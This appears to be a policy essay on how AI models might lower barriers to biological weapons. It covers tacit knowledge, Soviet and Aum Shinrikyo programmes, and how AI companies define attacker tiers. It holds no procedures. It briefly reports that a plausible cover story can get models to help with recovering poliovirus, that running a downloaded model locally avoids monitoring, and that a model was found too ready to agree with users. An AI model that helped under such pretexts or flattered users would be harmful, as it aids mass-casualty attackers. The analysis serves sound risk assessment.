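- Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do without its owner being able to say how, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge comes from belonging to a group. Collins gives the example of a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgement of how much variation in the finished bread is acceptable.

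In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, Collins says that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle become explicit, but that collective knowledge can't, as far as anyone can foresee. He uses "explicit" in several senses, one of which is that somebody could build a machine to do the job. A robot that rides a bicycle would make balance explicit in that sense without teaching a beginner to balance. For a capability threshold, the narrower question is whether a person could gain the ability from text, pictures or a coach. The table applies Collins's types to that question.

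| Type | Text | Images or video | Live coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Yes, once the author knows what the learner is missing | Yes, and a recording may show details that nobody thought to mention | Yes, and a coach can spot what the learner doesn't know to ask |
| Somatic | Only as a guide to practice | A better guide, but the learner still has to practise | The most useful of the three, because a coach can correct mistakes, but practice is still necessary |
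| Collective | No | No | Only if it amounts to joining the group and working in it for a long time |

The case for having a coach in the room is stronger than it appears from the table. In his sapphire paper, Collins describes things that words, diagrams and photographs can't convey but that a learner understands at once by seeing a demonstration or feeling the object. He also describes habits that matter to an experiment but that the expert has never noticed. A visitor picks up such a habit without either person knowing that anything important has been passed on. A coach on a video call could miss such a habit if it happened out of view.

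An AI model that answers typed questions can keep explaining for as long as the learner has questions. It is well suited to conveying relational knowledge, provided that someone has written down the missing detail or the model can work it out. A model that can also process photographs or video is closer to a coach, but it can't let the learner feel when something is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that models can already supply "some kinds" of tacit knowledge. Anthropic's definition of tacit knowledge includes both unwritten steps in a protocol and subtle visual cues. A typed answer can supply an unwritten step more easily than it can teach someone to recognize a visual cue.

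All of this knowledge feels the same to the person who lacks it. Collins uses this point to explain why earlier writers didn't distinguish the types, but it also means that a novice whose experiment fails can't tell whether they need one more sentence of instruction or a year of practice.

### Weapons programmes that had the instructions

MacKenzie and Spinardi began with a case in which some of the world's best-qualified physicists misjudged work outside their own training. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, expected the design to be the easy part. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because the work would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

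In June 1945 the Los Alamos physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy it and needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. That comparison is imperfect, because producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war took an enormous effort. Britain is better evidence about skill. Several British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, yet Britain also took longer than the project had and ran into many practical problems. Apparently, a few experienced individuals didn't bring back all of the practical knowledge held at Los Alamos.

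MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who insisted that their computer programs had not replaced human judgement. The United States then had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers, a tiny fraction of its physics PhDs. The two sociologists still accepted that outsiders who were willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

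The closest biological weapons parallel to the Fuchs documents is Soviet. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Russian institute that designed anthrax and smallpox weapons and sent samples and extensive protocols to other Soviet facilities. Staff there couldn't produce the weapons until the original designers came to work with them. The anthrax plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, took five years to succeed. The designers filled gaps in the staff's knowledge, but adapting the process to the local site and workforce took three additional years of experiments. These were state facilities under official orders to make the weapons, so the delay is hard to blame on a lack of qualifications.

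Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks tacit knowledge exists in individuals, teams and organisations. An individual's skill builds up over years, and some of it is unconscious. A team's communal knowledge is more than its members know separately, and it tends to disappear when they split up. An organisation's knowledge lies in its habits and how it arranges work. A new team could not learn another team's communal knowledge from text or video, and a coach could at best help the new team develop its own.

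Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that secrecy restricts the flow of knowledge among people within covert programmes, and that small state programmes and terrorist groups face the same intangible problems as large programmes.

The word "communal" has caused some confusion. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) suggests that AI laboratory assistants might lower the barrier posed by communal knowledge but leave the one posed by muscle memory largely unchanged. The paper uses "communal" for knowledge that comes from combining many areas of expertise, which a model trained on all those areas could plausibly supply. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses it for the understanding that a particular team develops by working together, which a model couldn't supply.

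Making a synthetic poliovirus took hands-on skill as well as materials and written protocols, according to Kathleen Vogel, a biochemist and social scientist. In 2002 virologists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made the virus with materials and equipment that anyone in the field could buy, and officials worried that terrorists could do the same. Vogel reports in *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* that the virologists got stuck on one preparation and succeeded only after they had developed a "sense" of when it was ready. Others who later tried to repeat the work without this sense failed, even though they had the protocols and free access to the materials. The skill has proved difficult to acquire, even among the few virologists who specialise in polio.

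This is the most direct evidence that a degree can be a misleading sign of hands-on skill, because the specialists who struggled had credentials in the relevant field and knew the relevant virus. But it comes from one laboratory's experience with one step, and Vogel doesn't claim to have settled how far it generalises. NC State's *The Devil's in the Details* reports that she doesn't consider synthetic biology ripe for use by terrorists, but sees significant gaps in knowledge of its everyday laboratory work.

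### The argument that words are enough

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), published by the research institute RAND, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that nobody should presume that making biological weapons requires tacit knowledge. They think AI companies are wrongly reassured by this presumption.

*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) summarizes Brent and McKelvey's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge for a technical project that people can't easily articulate. By this definition, knowledge stops being tacit as soon as someone expresses it. Brent and McKelvey then break tacit knowledge down into separate capabilities and ask whether a model could put guidance on each into words. They argue that language models can describe what they call "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures. They also review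 past efforts to document the construction of viruses, as evidence that text can convey this sort of work.

Their main human example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist whose bomb killed eight people in Oslo in July 2011. Breivik had no real scientific training and learned what he needed from the internet. He planned the project, obtained what he needed for it, made the components and assembled a working device. His notes, which were partly a record of the work and partly a guide for imitators, show him choosing between alternatives, dealing with unexpected problems and adjusting after failures. He also advised readers not to start work when tired or hungry, which is advice more likely to come from an experienced colleague than from a textbook.

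Brent and McKelvey devote a chapter to Breivik, who had no degree and taught himself from websites. They consider his operations easily more complex than scientists' laboratory work with animal viruses, so they argue that a motivated person with an AI model should be able to learn that work.

They then tested whether models could act as the teacher by asking three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about recovering live poliovirus from commercially made DNA. They judged the guidance accurate and concluded that it would apply to other viruses. They also warn that a plausible cover story can get a model to help, and that existing tests don't measure what AI could do for people who already have some skill.

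Writers who aren't concerned with AI lend them some support. Shariati (2008), in *Comment on "Learning to build the bomb"*, argued against Carrigan that no sharp line permanently separates explicit from tacit knowledge. Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, found that communications technology had partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. Collins himself lists several ways a difficult experiment becomes routine: contact between scientists brings hidden details into the open, better theory explains habits nobody had noticed, and eventually someone packages the procedure so that users no longer need the skill. In a small pilot study, Anthropic found that novices coped surprisingly well with basic laboratory tasks even without a model.

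### Putting something into words and being able to do it

The RAND argument starts with a definition by which tacit knowledge becomes explicit once someone expresses it. This doesn't show that all tacit knowledge can be expressed, or that a reader who understands the words can do the task. Someone could read an accurate swimming manual that includes everything words can convey and still sink. The RAND approach works well for relational knowledge, where the missing words are the whole problem. For somatic knowledge, the words help a person practise. Dividing a task into parts may remove a team's communal knowledge, which lies in how people fit the parts together.

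Vogel reports that people with protocols and materials failed to repeat the 2002 poliovirus experiment, while Brent and McKelvey report that models can accurately guide a user through recovering poliovirus. These reports could both be right, because Vogel describes what happened when people tried to do the work, and Brent and McKelvey assess the quality of the instructions. Brent and McKelvey did not test whether people without the skill could succeed at the bench with a model's help, so their findings do not contradict hers. The randomised laboratory trial described earlier did test novices at the bench, and access to a model did not significantly improve their results.

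Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disputes the claim that AI can talk a novice through the difficulties. She argues that a person without enough knowledge of the field can't tell good advice from bad, and that AI-generated protocols can contain critical errors. This objection weakens as models make fewer mistakes. Her other objection applies even to accurate instructions, because they come from one laboratory and somebody has to adapt them to the equipment, supplies and staff skills of another. A model could help with this if the user described the local conditions well, but a novice may not know which conditions matter. Collins found the same difficulty in pairs of professional physicists, where neither knew what the other needed to be told.

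Her historical cases also have limits. The Soviet plants had to produce a particular weapon on an industrial scale, and the physicists in Glasgow had to match a record measurement, whereas an attacker working alone can settle for anything that does harm. How much this difference supports the RAND side depends on the harm a threshold covers. A crude result might be enough for an attack that kills a few people, but Anthropic's lower threshold requires the potential for catastrophic damage, so more of the Soviet difficulties apply there. The Soviet staff also had only documents and occasional visitors to learn from, so their experience is weak evidence about a novice who can ask questions all day.

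### Does an explosives case carry over to biology?

Like a biological project, Breivik's had many stages, and he had to obtain materials without attracting attention and solve problems that his sources hadn't anticipated. He also took the project from a first idea to an attack, whereas most assessments of AI look only at the early stages. His case is evidence against the view that complex technical work always requires an apprenticeship.

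How hard a task is to learn alone depends on feedback as well as complexity. Self-taught people have to notice their mistakes to learn from them, so a long task with clear feedback can be easier to learn alone than a short one without it. Someone making an explosive can find out fairly directly whether a batch works, whereas someone growing a microbe may not know for a long time that something has gone wrong, or at which stage, and may need other skills to check.

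Living material is also less predictable than chemicals. According to the publisher's description of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, specialised knowledge matters more in biological weapons work because organisms are sensitive to their environment and to handling. Ouagrham-Gormley reports that the American and Soviet programmes, both large organisations with experienced staff, faced contamination problems that they were at times unable to overcome. Brent and McKelvey's comparison covers how complicated the operations are, but not how often an operation fails when someone performs it exactly as before.

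The Breivik case is therefore good evidence that an amateur can manage the planning, purchasing and persistence, which are much the same for any weapon. It is weaker evidence about handling organisms, for which Vogel's poliovirus study is more relevant.

### One success and an unknown number of failures

Breivik's case shows that an untrained person can succeed at a difficult technical project, but not how likely that is. Nobody knows how many people started something similar and gave up, blew themselves up or bought a gun instead. The barrier was low if he was one of ten who tried seriously and high if he was one of a thousand, and we can't determine which from his notes.

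A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two questions are. If each untrained person who makes a serious attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and *n* such people try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If 100 people try independently and each has a 1% chance of success (*n* = 100, *q* = 1%), the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. A barrier that stops 99 out of 100 people is high, so one success doesn't show that a barrier is low. But a high barrier is less reassuring than it sounds, because someone will probably get past it if enough people try.

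The critics of the RAND paper also generalise from individual cases, but to the opposite conclusion. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed to weaponise anthrax even though it had relevant written protocols, but one group's failure doesn't show how often such attempts fail. The Soviet plants that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes did eventually succeed. Researchers chose all of these cases because they are dramatic and well documented, while small attempts that failed unnoticed left no records to study.

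*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* points out that if AI assistants make a laboratory feat seem more achievable, more people may try it, and one of them may succeed. A physicist told Collins that one type of laser took great patience to start, and that people who didn't already know it could work would never have believed it. The Livermore physicists also considered it an advantage to know that a bomb was possible. A model could give an amateur this kind of confidence without improving their manual skill.

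### Drawing a tier by degree

If Brent and McKelvey are right, an undergraduate degree sets the floor of the novice tier too high. Breivik didn't have the kind of degree Anthropic gives as an example. He arguably also lacked OpenAI's "basic relevant technical background" when he began, though he had something like it by the end. A company that considered only science graduates would overlook determined amateurs, who are part of a much larger population. On this view, a better description of a novice would specify how long the person will persist and how well they learn from written advice, but not their schooling.

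If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel are right, a doctorate is too low a standard for expertise. Recent PhDs who have never handled the relevant material or worked together may be closer to novices than you would expect from their CVs. A model that replaced the missing specialist in Anthropic's CB-2 would give them the part of her knowledge that can be put into words, but not her manual skill, her trained eye, or the habits she had developed with her colleagues.

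Both positions count against using a degree as the main marker, but for opposite reasons, and they lead to different predictions. If most of the missing knowledge is relational, a good enough model should bring a biology graduate close to PhD level, and the gap between the two should shrink with each new generation of models. If most of it is somatic or communal, the gap should remain, and people who already have bench experience should gain the most from the models.

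A policy could describe practice directly, for example with "has carried out this kind of work unaided in the past five years" instead of "has a recent PhD from a top international programme". Practice is harder for a recruiter to check than a degree, but it is much closer to what the threshold is meant to describe.

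## What do money, equipment, time and a team add to skill?

Even an exact description of someone's laboratory experience leaves out their money, equipment, time and colleagues. We would expect a bacteriologist with two million dollars, three colleagues and three years to achieve more than an equally skilled one with a salary and a spare room.

Some resources replace missing skill. A person who can't play the piano can hire a pianist. Other resources help only people who already have the skill, so a better piano wouldn't help someone who can't play. Economists call the first kind substitutes and the second complements. Some equipment is partly both. A player piano has part of the pianist's skill built in, but someone still has to maintain it.

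### A rich cult with science degrees

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that failed to weaponise anthrax, began as a yoga school and worked on biological and chemical weapons between 1990 and 1995. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a team that interviewed former members, several of whom had been sentenced to death. The team's study, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), is the fullest account of the weapons programme.

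Aum Shinrikyo had about 4,000 members at the end of 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. Bleek, who helped with the early stages of Danzig's research, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult spent "millions of dollars" on its unconventional weapons, but gives no total. For comparison, the cult spent about $7 million on the 1990 parliamentary election.

Danzig and colleagues profile six people who formed the core of the cult's scientific leadership.

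| Leader | Education | Role in the cult |
|---|---|---|
| Hideo Murai | Physics degree, Osaka University | Head of science and technology |
| Fumihiro Joyu | Master's in telecommunications, Waseda University | Head of foreign affairs |
| Kiyohide Hayakawa | Graduate study in landscape planning, Osaka Prefecture University | Purchasing and construction |
| Seiichi Endo | Degree in agricultural and veterinary science, then graduate research in virology at Kyoto University | Head of the biological programme |
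| Tomomasa Nakagawa | Medical degree, Kyoto Prefectural University of Medicine | Asahara's doctor, with an occasional part in both programmes |
| Masami Tsuchiya | Master's in chemistry, University of Tsukuba | Chief chemist in practice, but of low rank |

The biological programme apparently harmed nobody. The chemical programme produced the nerve agent sarin, which the cult released in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill.

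### Money

Money can replace skill by paying for a specialist or a finished service. But a company that needs a bacteriologist can advertise for one, interview several and check their references, and a group planning mass murder can't. Danzig and colleagues found that Aum had little trouble getting funds, information and materials but lacked practical knowledge. In principle, the cult could have paid someone who had it, but it usually recruited by listing the believers it already trusted and picking whoever seemed the closest fit for the job.

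When Aum's sarin plant ran into difficulties, Joyu tried to hire a Russian chemical engineer with experience of producing sarin, but he didn't get one. The cult also made things itself that it could have bought more efficiently, partly to stay hidden and partly because its leaders thought this would be quicker and cheaper.

A secret project therefore gets less skill for its money than a legal one with the same budget. With $5 million, a biotechnology company might hire a competent team, while a terrorist group might buy a lot of equipment that none of its members can use properly.

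An AI model could change this more for a rich group than for a poor one. It could give the rich group some of a specialist's advice without the group approaching a stranger who might go to the police. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold describes almost exactly this situation. Using a model isn't private if its developer monitors accounts, but a group could avoid that monitoring by running a downloaded model on its own computers.

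Money also pays for more attempts, up to a point. If an attempt costs *c* and takes time *d*, an actor with budget *B* and total time *T*, working on one attempt at a time, can make about

*n* = the smaller of *B*/*c* and *T*/*d*

Suppose that each attempt costs $5,000, takes a month and has a 10% chance of success. Someone with $20,000 and a year can afford four attempts, which gives about a 34% chance of at least one success. With $1 million, the same person has time for only twelve attempts, which raises the chance to about 72%. A second million adds nothing unless it pays for attempts in parallel, which would probably require more people. Someone with only a weekend can't complete even one attempt, whatever the budget.

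This arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has some chance of success. If the same misunderstanding causes every attempt to fail, the twelfth is no more likely to succeed than the first.

### Equipment

Most specialised equipment complements skill. Aum, for example, built its sarin plant after Tsuchiya had already made the agent on a small scale. About 100 members helped to build or run the plant, and Asahara ordered it to produce two tonnes a day. The builders rushed, the plant leaked, and a serious accident followed in July 1994. Aum stopped running the plant that December.

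In the first edition of their study, Danzig and colleagues thought that the plant's methods had produced a small amount of sarin. In the second edition, they concluded that the cult made significant quantities in the laboratory but never achieved factory production. The cult's money had bought a building and a workforce, but nobody in the cult had run a chemical factory before.

Ordinary equipment helped the cult more. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report carried by CNAS, which published the study, describes how the cult could buy suitable equipment and materials for its chemical work on the open market. Commercial products like these can have some of their makers' skill built in, so the user needs less. They help a novice most when they work as delivered and any failure is obvious.

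Access to a shared laboratory can be more useful than owning the same equipment. A student at a university laboratory gets supplies and help from colleagues who know how to fix things, which someone with the same instruments in a garage would lack. For an attacker, the garage's privacy partly offsets this disadvantage, because colleagues in a shared laboratory can notice what somebody is doing.

### Time

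Time can replace skill by letting people learn from their failures. Danzig and colleagues regard this as the main reason Aum got as far as it did. The cult repeatedly dropped its weapons work, returned to it and changed its approach. Fox News' *Study* quotes their conclusion: "Terrorists need time; time will be used for trial and error".

They also offer a rule of thumb that a maker of conventional bombs needs days to produce a weapon, a chemist weeks, a biologist months, and nuclear terrorists years. These estimates are for people who already have the relevant training. A novice would have to acquire it first, and nobody has a comparable rule for how long that takes.

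In biology, Aum often couldn't tell what had gone wrong, so it learned little from its failures. In 1990 it made about 50 batches of what it hoped was botulinum toxin. One member fell into a tank of the product and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of illness. Nakagawa's own tests also suggested that the product wasn't toxic, though not conclusively. The cult sprayed the liquid around Tokyo anyway. When nothing happened, some leaders blamed the product and others blamed the sprayers or the wind.

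Calendar time also overstates how long Aum worked. In the autumn of 1990, police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult expected a raid to follow and dismantled its weapons facilities, although the police didn't know about them. It largely gave up biological work for the next two years. In 1995 it again expected a raid and carried out the subway attack early. Danzig and colleagues think that a fully prepared attack would have been far more destructive. A group may achieve less in five years of interrupted work under threat of discovery than in two years of undisturbed work.

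Nakagawa believed that Aum would have mass-produced sarin within a few more years. He was well placed to observe the programme, but he was also one of the people who had failed to make it work.

### A team

A team can cover more specialities than one person, and its members can check each other's work. Aum should have had both advantages, but its leaders kept the important tasks among themselves. Bleek estimates that about a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out the cult's crimes, while ordinary members helped in the production facilities, often without knowing what the facilities were for. That protected the secret but left most of the workforce unable to point out mistakes.

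A simple calculation shows why a covert group might accept that cost. If each person who knows the secret has a probability *l* of exposing it in any year, the chance that *m* people keep it for *t* years is

(1 − *l*)^(*mt*)

If each person has a 2% chance per year of revealing a secret, three people have a 94% chance of keeping it for one year, and thirty people have a 16% chance of keeping it for three years. Adding people or time increases what a team can do but, unlike in a legal project, also increases the chance that somebody stops it.

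Lack of trust within the group was also a problem. Endo owed his position more to his religious standing and fundraising than to his skill in biology, and his programme continued through repeated failures because he was senior. In April 1994 Tsuchiya, a quiet junior member, objected that the plant was going to use a worse production method than his own. His superiors reprimanded him and used the other method, although by his account the two people backing it knew nothing about chemistry. According to CNAS, leaders also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. By then the cult had killed one member who tried to leave, which probably discouraged frank criticism.

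Outside advice might have helped, but Danzig and colleagues found that second opinions were hard to get in such a secretive group. An AI model could provide one at any time, though it might not be a good one. In tests described in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), specialists found that Claude Opus 4.6, released early that year, sped up their research but was overconfident, too ready to agree with them and poor at separating good ideas from implausible ones. Newer models may be better critics, but Asahara's deputies might have ignored even an excellent critic, since they ignored Tsuchiya.

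Danzig and colleagues expect other terrorist groups to run into the same difficulties, with two exceptions. They would worry more about a group with state support, because governments, though they also keep secrets, have larger workforces and can bring in outside experts. They would also worry more about a group that already had many members with experience in biology, because it wouldn't need to recruit them.

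### Why did chemistry go better than biology?

Aum ran both programmes under the same leader, with the same source of money and the same fear of the police. These shared conditions alone can't explain why only one programme killed people.

The most obvious difference was how well each man's background fit his task. Tsuchiya had studied chemistry and worked on chemical weapons. Endo had studied viruses, but his programme used bacteria, and Danzig and colleagues judge that his knowledge of bacteria was more conceptual than practical. His degree qualified him as the cult's biologist, but he had so little experience of this kind of work that he was close to a novice.

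Biology and chemistry also differ as subjects. CNAS quotes Danzig as saying that growing bacteria requires "a hands-on feel", while a suitably trained chemist can follow a recipe. Bleek agrees that tacit skill matters more with living organisms. Aum's case can't show how much of the gap came from the subject and how much from the person, because Aum never put an experienced bacteriologist in charge of the biology. The chemistry was also harder than following a recipe, given what happened at the plant.

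Bad management wasted the cult's skill in chemistry and hid its lack of skill in biology. Bleek thinks that Aum's struggles had as much to do with bungling as with the difficulty of biological weapons, and warns that a future group may be less inept. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, emphasised that the cult failed despite impressive resources, dedicated staff and high motivation. If the main obstacle was the biology, another well-funded group will probably fail too, but if it was how Asahara ran things, Aum's failure is much less reassuring.

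Aum's choice of projects was also erratic. It bought land in Australia to look for uranium, sent members to Serbia to study Nikola Tesla's papers on earthquake machines, and took an interest in plasma guns. These projects used up money and attention, but they don't explain why chemistry did better than biology. Asahara blamed the biological failures on American warnings about bioterrorism, which he decided were a trick to make groups like his waste their time, though Bleek doubts this.

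Luck both helped and hurt the cult. The police were slow to investigate even after finding an Aum badge at the home of a murdered critic. But the cult, fearing discovery, destroyed its purest sarin some months before the subway attack, and the attack would otherwise have killed more people. The death toll is therefore a poor measure of what the cult could do, and Danzig and colleagues conclude that its chemical capability was greater than the attack showed.

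A poor match between people's skills and their work seems to best explain the difference between the programmes, and bad management seems to best explain much of the waste in both. The evidence is weakest on biology, because Endo, who knew most about it, was unwilling to talk to the researchers. Bleek calls the biological failure "over determined", meaning that several obstacles were each probably enough to cause it. If so, adding one missing resource would have achieved little. More money would not have helped, and even a model that gave Endo perfect advice on bacteria would have left the cult's other problems in place.

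### How much is "moderately resourced"?

Aum was extremely rich for a terrorist group but poor compared with the Soviet weapons programme, so either "well-resourced" or "moderately resourced" would be a fair description, depending on the comparison.

Anthropic's documents show how much such a phrase can cover. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". By February 2026 the example was "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", with no mention of a state. That month's *Risk Report* calls this actor "moderately resourced", "well-resourced", "moderately well-resourced" and "already-sufficiently-resourced" in different places. It gives no figure for any of these terms and also refers to evidence of secret government weapons programmes, so a reader could picture anything from a small state's laboratory to a dozen people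 with a generous backer.

In May 2026 Anthropic replaced the phrase with the current CB-2 wording, which refers to a well-resourced team. Anthropic described the change as a clarification, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The current policy gives "millions of dollars" as an example. The lower threshold has no figure, but the *Risk Report* describes the people that threshold concerns as having "limited resources" and "relatively modest resources".

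Defining "moderately resourced" by a sum of money would help, but it wouldn't be enough, because an assessor needs to know which resource a group lacks. The term combines money and people into one level, so an assessor could reasonably apply it both to a group with $5 million and no specialists and to six experienced biologists with $50,000 between them. A model that answers technical questions well might give the first group much of the expertise it lacks but add little to what the biologists already know. A model that finds cheaper ways to do the same work would help the biologists more.

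A description such as "four biology graduates with $200,000, a rented workshop and eighteen months, working in secret" would be more useful, because even people who disputed the numbers would be discussing the same attackers.

### A weekend or a year

Leaving time out of an actor's description can change what a test result means. In a two-day trial by Anthropic, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored an average of 63%, compared with 25% for those with only the internet, but every plan contained critical failures. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to infer from such results how much a model would help someone carry out a complex project over months.

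More time could make the danger look greater or smaller. A novice with a year could return to the plan, ask the model better questions as they learned more, and correct some of the critical failures. But people with only the internet could also use the year to read textbooks, take a course and catch up on some of what the model had told the others in an afternoon. If much of a model's benefit is speed, uplift should be largest when people have little time and shrink as they get more.

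A novice with a year and some money can try to carry out a plan and discover that part of it doesn't work, whereas a weekend is only long enough to produce the plan. Graders could make a two-day trial more informative by recording, for each critical failure, whether a persistent novice would probably have noticed it and roughly how many weeks and dollars that would have taken.

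## Can skill and resources be put on a single scale?

A specialist with little money has more skill than a rich amateur but fewer resources, and a single scale would have to rank one above the other. The words "novice" and "expert" suggest such a scale, running from the least capable attackers to the most capable. If every attacker had a place on it, a company would only have to find the lowest point at which its model gave dangerous help.

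### The case for one scale

Skill, money and people often increase together. An organisation with more money can hire better staff, buy better equipment and keep going for longer, and skilled people tend to attract funding. A national intelligence agency is easy to rank above a teenager with a laptop because the agency has more of all three.

*Categorizing Threat* (Duggan, Thomas and colleagues, 2007), from the US government research centre Sandia National Laboratories, relies on this pattern in its scale of attackers. It assumes that groups with more technical staff will "necessarily" have greater determination, knowledge and access. Numbered levels are useful because much of what governments know about the most capable attackers is secret. An intelligence agency can use a level to warn an electricity company about the kind of attacker it faces without revealing who the attacker is.

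AI companies also have to make a single decision about safeguards, and staff working towards a release date can't test a model against 12,500 actor profiles. A short scale also prevents a company from cherry-picking, from thousands of profiles, the few attackers its model helped least.

Research on learning also offers some support. Around 1980, Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus, at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed that people learn a skill in stages. In the version Zhang uses, these are novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. A novice driver follows fixed rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, regardless of traffic. A competent driver chooses a plan to suit the situation, and an expert responds to the road without consciously working out what to do. The stages come in order, so it makes sense to call one driver more advanced than another.

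The Dreyfus ladder describes one person learning one skill. An expert driver who takes up flying starts again near the bottom. Aum Shinrikyo's chief biologist was in a similar position when he had to work with bacteria after studying viruses. The ladder also leaves out money, equipment and colleagues.

Even people who want to rank skill alone disagree about the middle of the scale. According to Zhang, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley places "sub-experts" between novices and experts, and defines them as having advanced theoretical knowledge of a discipline but no practical experience of weapons development. Duggan and colleagues' intermediate level is almost the opposite, combining strong practical knowledge with a low or moderate amount of theory. "Medium skill" could therefore describe either a recent PhD or an experienced technician.

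### When does one attacker outrank another?

Some comparisons need no judgement about which attribute matters more. Write each actor as a list of scores, one for each attribute:

*a* = (*a*₁, *a*₂, ..., *a*ₖ)

Actor A outranks actor B if A is at least as good as B on every attribute and better on at least one. This is a partial order, which means it can leave some pairs unranked. If A has more money and B has more skill, neither outranks the other.

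Zhang profiles such a pair in full, a radicalised microbiology researcher working alone and a group of five criminal hackers.

| Attribute | Lone researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Knowledge of the field | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Organisation | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Infrastructure | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Money | 1 of 5 (under $1,000) | 3 of 5 ($50,000 to $1 million) |
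| Time | 4 of 5 (one to six months) | 2 of 5 (a day to a week) |

The group is ahead on four attributes and the researcher on two. Zhang points out that a policy could describe both as "moderately capable actors", although they need different kinds of help. The researcher already has much of the relevant knowledge and might want help with planning, while the hackers mostly lack knowledge of their target. Even comparing their knowledge scores is doubtful, since one concerns microbiology and the other hacking.

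The level numbers show only an order, so adding them up cannot settle the matter. The step from a week to a month need not equal the step from $1,000 to $50,000. With the current numbering, the researcher totals 13 and the group 15. If an assessor renumbered the five time levels 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8, they would still be in the right order, but the researcher would lead by 16 to 15.

Pairs like this are common. If two of Zhang's 12,500 profiles are picked uniformly at random, one outranks the other only about 10% of the time. That figure exaggerates the problem, because real attributes are correlated and many of the profiles are unlikely.

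Even a strong correlation between skill and resources would leave many pairs of people without a clear ranking. Suppose that skill and money each follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.8, which is very high for two traits of this kind. In about one in five pairs of people, the more skilled person would still have less money. With six attributes and a correlation of 0.8 between every two of them, each person would be ahead of the other on at least one attribute in about 45% of pairs.

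The attackers who matter most for a threshold are probably harder to rank on a single scale than attackers in general. These are the people who would fail without a model but might succeed with it. Because they fall just short of success, they are likely to have plenty of either money or skill and little of the other, even if the two rise together in the wider population. The same pattern occurs among students who narrowly miss a university place that depends on their combined marks in mathematics and English. Good students tend to do well in both subjects, but in this group the better mathematicians must be worse at English, or they would have got in.

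### A lone PhD against five graduates

An index turns the list of attributes into one number, usually by giving each attribute a weight and adding. With *S* for skill, *R* for resources and *w* for the weights, it is:

*V* = *w*ₛ*S* + *w*ᵣ*R*

The ratio *w*ₛ/*w*ᵣ is how much extra money and labour would make up for one missing point of skill. The index can rank attackers correctly on every task only if this ratio is the same for all tasks. Tasks may differ in difficulty, so that one requires a *V* of 50 and another a *V* of 80. But if money can replace skill easily on one task and hardly at all on another, no single set of weights will work for both.

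The following example uses invented numbers to show what goes wrong with a single scale. A lone PhD has little money but can use a university laboratory. Five graduates have less skill but a large budget. Each project has four stages, each of which depends on either skill or resources.

| Actor | Chance of passing a skill stage | Chance of passing a resource stage |
|---|---|---|
| Lone PhD | 90% | 40% |
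| Five graduates | 60% | 90% |

Project A has three skill stages and one resource stage, while Project B has one skill stage and three resource stages. Two obvious ways to score an actor on a project are to average its chances of passing the four stages or to multiply them. Multiplying gives the chance of passing every stage if the stages are independent and the actor gets one attempt at each.

| Project | PhD, average | Graduates, average | PhD, multiplied | Graduates, multiplied |
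|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77.5% | 67.5% | 29% | 19% |
| B | 52.5% | 82.5% | 6% | 44% |
| A, if the PhD loses the laboratory | 70% | 67.5% | 7% | 19% |

The PhD is ahead on Project A and the graduates are ahead on Project B, whichever method the assessor uses. An index with equal weights would give the PhD 65 and the graduates 75 on both projects, so it would rank the two wrongly on Project A. Multiplying doesn't produce a single scale either, because it still counts skill three times and resources once on Project A, and the reverse on Project B.

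In the last row, the PhD loses access to the laboratory, and their chance of passing a resource stage falls from 40% to 10%. The PhD still has the higher average, because three strong stages make up for one weak one. That average is misleading for a project in which every stage has to work, since someone who fails at one stage doesn't finish. Multiplying the chances accounts for this, and the PhD's chance of completing Project A falls to 7%, well below the graduates' 19%.

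More time can reduce the effect of a weak stage but not remove it. If both actors could make ten independent attempts at every stage, the graduates would almost certainly complete Project A. The PhD without a laboratory would have about a 65% chance, and nearly all of the risk of failure would come from the one resource stage.

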